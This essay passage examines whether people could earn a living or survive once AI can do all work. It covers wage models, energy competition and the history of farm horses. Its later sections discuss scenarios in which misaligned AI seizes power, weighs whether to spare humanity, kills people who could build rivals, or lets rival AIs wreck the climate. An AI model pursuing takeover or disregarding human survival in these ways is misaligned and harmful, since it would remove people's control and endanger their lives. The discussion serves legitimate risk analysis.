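The same figures also limit the doctor's pay. The AI could do the work of a human appointment in a fifth of an hour, and that time is worth $400 in engineering. If patients bid the price of a human appointment above $400, the AI would earn more in medicine than in engineering and could be moved there. If chips became so plentiful that an hour of AI earned only $20 in any job, the limit would fall to $4.

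So far, the evidence on chips favours Smith. In June 2026 Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had since appeared. Smarter models had made each hour of computing more valuable. But AI still could not do most physical work at the time, and the rise doesn't show that the price will hold once supply catches up.

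### When people and AI need the same energy

Having a comparative advantage in medicine doesn't guarantee that the doctor can earn enough to live. Suppose the doctor earns $1,000 a day from seeing five patients and needs 100 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and everything else. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $10. If AI can turn a kilowatt-hour into $12 of engineering and power stations can't meet the demand, the price may rise to $12 per kilowatt-hour. The doctor would then need $1,200 a day to live but still earn only $1,000, even though medicine would still be the doctor's comparative advantage.

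Smith accepts this and considers it the main economic danger of AI. He notes that farming companies use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, and expects that most governments would step in before people starved. He also doubts that energy will be the only limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years.

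Matthew Barnett is less optimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He considers AI that could do every job, including physical ones, and starts from a standard equation for the economy:

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

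*L* is the number of workers, human or AI, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. The following table uses invented exponents to show how wages change if technology and land stay the same:

| What grows 1,000-fold | *a*, *b*, *c* | New wage as a share of the old |
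|---|---|---|
| Workers only | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6% |
| Workers and capital | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 50% |
| Workers and capital, with land more important | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 13% |

Wages fall most if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they use. This could happen, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the US railway network that quickly. But AI would also improve technology. To restore the old wage, technology has to become 16 times as productive in the first row but only twice as productive in the second.

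Barnett thinks technology may keep wages up for many years, but not for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, scarce land and energy will push wages down. That argument is convincing over thousands of years, but it gives little support to a forecast for the next 20. The one-in-three estimate has to rest mainly on whether AI workers or factories multiply faster, which is uncertain.

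As Barnett puts it, there may always be a job for someone willing to accept an arbitrarily low wage, but that wage might not be enough to live on. Before the industrial revolution, if wages fell too low, some workers died, labor became scarcer, and wages recovered. AI workers would remove this lower limit on wages. If they could run on less energy than a person needs, they could keep multiplying at wages that would starve people.

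### A steady wage in a growing economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a conclusion between Smith's and Barnett's. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. If AI can do everything and computing power keeps growing, AI will eventually take over all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may keep some supplementary work because using chips for it would be wasteful.

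People's wages then depend on how much computing power their work saves, as the $400 ceiling did in the doctor example. Wages settle at a fixed level while the rest of the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, or at most about 10^28 for all of humanity. The world's computers now perform about 10^21, but could reach 10^54 in the long run. Human work would then account for about one part in 10^26 of total computing power.

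A tiny share of a vast economy could still be a good income. Restrepo proves that, in his model, people's total wages never fall below their level before AI. People could always set up a zone without AI and work there as before, so they must earn at least as much outside it. Individual workers can still lose, especially when AI suddenly learns the last task that only they could do.

The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI can also use, because the zone would have to outbid the rest of the economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand these supplies, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But the rents go to whoever owns the land or energy supply. In the energy example, a doctor with shares in a power station might get rich, while a doctor without any would go hungry.

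### Work that customers want a person to do

AI can't take over a job if customers are paying for the person. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. As automation makes goods cheaper, people will have more money left for services in which human attention is part of the value. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each café.

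Imas and a colleague also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints that were either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent, but raised the value of prints made with AI by only 21 per cent. This shows that some buyers care who made a picture. It is weaker evidence about whether patients will pay extra for a human nurse when a machine gives better care. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say in how many jobs people value human work this way.

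Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, expects spending on such work to remain a negligible share of the economy. In the same conversation with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that once machines had supplied enough yurts, yogurt and transport, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented many more things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed tiny.

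People also can't live by serving each other if most of what they buy comes from machines. Suppose shareholders receive $100 in dividends, and everyone spends a fifth of their income on services from other people. The shareholders pay workers $20, those workers pay others $4, and so on, so workers earn $25 in total. Without the dividends they would earn nothing, so such work can spread the income from machines more widely but can't replace it.

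Customers' preference for people may also weaken. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday and work tasks, found that people who had used AI for a task tended to want more of that task automated, while those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling tended to want less. Using AI may make people more willing to automate, or people who liked the idea of AI may have tried it sooner.

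### What happened to American horses

Writers on AI often compare unneeded workers to horses. The agricultural economist J. J. Csorba reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) that American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that they cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs.

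The remaining horses and mules still had a comparative advantage in light work such as planting. But in 1956 two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days, which was too little work to justify feeding them for a year. About 40 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958 were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for cats and dogs.

Some horses did well during the same period. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* notes that thoroughbred breeding began to grow steadily in the 1920s. The United States had 6.65 million horses in 2023, according to the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA*, which lists racing, recreation and competition as major uses. That is about twice as many as in 1960, although the earlier count may leave out horses kept off farms. Horses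 recovered because people enjoyed them and could afford to keep them.

The comparison with horses fails in important ways. People can buy shares in AI companies and elect governments that tax AI, whereas horses owned nothing and had no vote. Their owners kept everything they earned and decided whether they bred. Some customers also care whether a person serves them, while most farmers didn't care whether a horse or an engine pulled the plough.

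The history of horses therefore shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would survive without one. The comparison would be closer if people lost their property and political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### What it would cost to spare people

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse, because people can also live on investments and other income. This depends on people keeping what they own. If they lost it, they would need whoever controlled the AI to support them, or at least to leave them alone.

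A rich enough economy could easily afford to support everyone. Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, which is most of what the world now produces. In an economy 1,000 times larger, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of output. A few owners who cared only slightly about others could then keep everyone alive, provided that AI had not bid up the price of food and energy.

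Some advocates of fast AI development argue that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only that fraction of its power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered this argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77, he pointed out, and Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. A low price makes a gift easier only for someone who already wants to give it.

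People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. The AI would sell it only if what people made with it were worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky compares this to the arrival of Europeans in America, where the inhabitants' work was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the inhabitants' land.

He also argues that an AI that did care about people could keep them alive even if the solar system were not large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 5 millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but still only a small part of that sunlight. People's survival therefore depends mainly on whether the AI, or whoever controls it, cares about them at all.

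### How much caring would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt thinks people could survive even if AI cared about them very little. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers misaligned AI that has seized effectively all power. Keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. He guesses there is about a 70 per cent chance that such AI would have some small reason to spare people and that this would be enough to save most of them from its industrial expansion. Allowing for other dangers, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, and expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort, and the figures are guesses.

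Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, makes a similar argument in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI researcher Nate Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Societies spend far more than that protecting nature or honouring gods that many people don't believe in. Christiano therefore finds it hard to be confident that an AI would not care even that much about the civilization that made it.

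One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that caring a little about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer that people live but want an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replies that he means caring enough to give up a little to help people survive. He says few people would kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy, even if they usually try to do the most good overall.

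Even if keeping people alive required only a small sacrifice from an AI, whether it did so would depend on how much it valued them relative to its other aims. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also warns that an AI might care about something close to humanity and replace people with a version it liked better.

The estimate of a billionth also assumes that AI will spread far beyond Earth. While it remains here, people take up a large share of the resources it could use, since farming alone covers nearly half of the planet's habitable land. The most dangerous time may therefore come after AI stops needing people but before it has much room to expand.

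### Deaths that nobody intends

An AI economy could kill people as a by-product of its growth. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If AI industry doubled its power use every year from that level, drawing on nuclear reactors or power beamed down from space, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 years. Earth would become too hot for people well before then. Christiano considers a ruined climate a more plausible cause of death than the loss of sunlight.

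Pollution could have a similar effect. Robots don't breathe, so the operators of a factory with no human workers and no neighbours who can sue have less reason to keep poisons out of the air and water.

Food could run short even without environmental damage. About half of humanity depends on crops grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make mostly from natural gas. If data centres outbid those factories for gas, harvests would shrink. Landowners could also earn more by replacing farms with solar panels. Each sale would be legal and voluntary, and the buyers might never learn who went hungry as a result.

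Billions of people could die in this way without humanity becoming extinct. Some people would still have their own land, and others would farm without factory-made fertilizer, as everyone once did. Anyone who argues that humanity would become extinct must also explain why nobody intervenes effectively, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and a food shortage leaves many chances to intervene. Planet-wide heat or darkness would leave far fewer, so either is a more plausible cause of extinction without malice. But both are slow and visible enough that people with any remaining power would probably try to stop them.

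Competition could make an AI ignore the danger to people even if it cared about them. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If two rival AIs double in size every month and one pauses for a month to protect the climate, it will stay half the other's size. It could then lose the war, whereas a united civilization might lose only a billionth of its resources from the same delay.

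The same pressure leads firms to drop their reviewers, but much more is at stake here. It is also the best reason to doubt that a little kindness would be enough for people to survive. An agreement between the rivals to protect the climate could remove the pressure. It would be easier to check than a rule requiring human approval of drone strikes, because satellites can measure heat.

### Who supports people now

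Billions of people already live without selling any work, including children, pensioners and those too ill to have a job. This shows that people don't have to be economically useful to survive. But some of what protects them would be missing if AI did all the work:

| Protection | How it helps pensioners | If AI needed nobody's work |
|---|---|---|
| Property | They have savings and pensions | Helps owners for as long as courts protect them |
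| Law and votes | They are a large group of voters | Helps while officials and AI systems obey the law |
| Self-interest | Workers expect to grow old too | Disappears, since an AI will never become a human pensioner |
| Affection | Their families care about them | Remains between people, but families may have little to give |
| Force | They can rely on the police and army | Helps if people still control the police and army |

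Property and law depend on force. Native Americans had their own rules about land, but settlers with stronger armies could ignore them. People could retain some force by keeping control of weapons, power stations and the switches that turn off data centres.

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would still have a reason to kill them, because they could build a rival to it. A commenter answered that guarding them would take few resources, even with several superintelligent police for each person. People guarded this way might survive, but they would be prisoners.

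Affection is the clearest source of support for people with severe disabilities who have never been able to work. Their families and many strangers want them to live, so laws provide them with money and care. But the people who provide that care can usually work, vote and protest.

People who are not needed may be killed if their government stops wanting them to live. Doctors and officials in Nazi Germany murdered roughly 250,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses, whom the regime called a burden. After relatives and clergy protested, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings in August 1941, though the killing continued in secret by other means. The victims had no power over the regime, but the regime was at war and needed the support of the people who protested.
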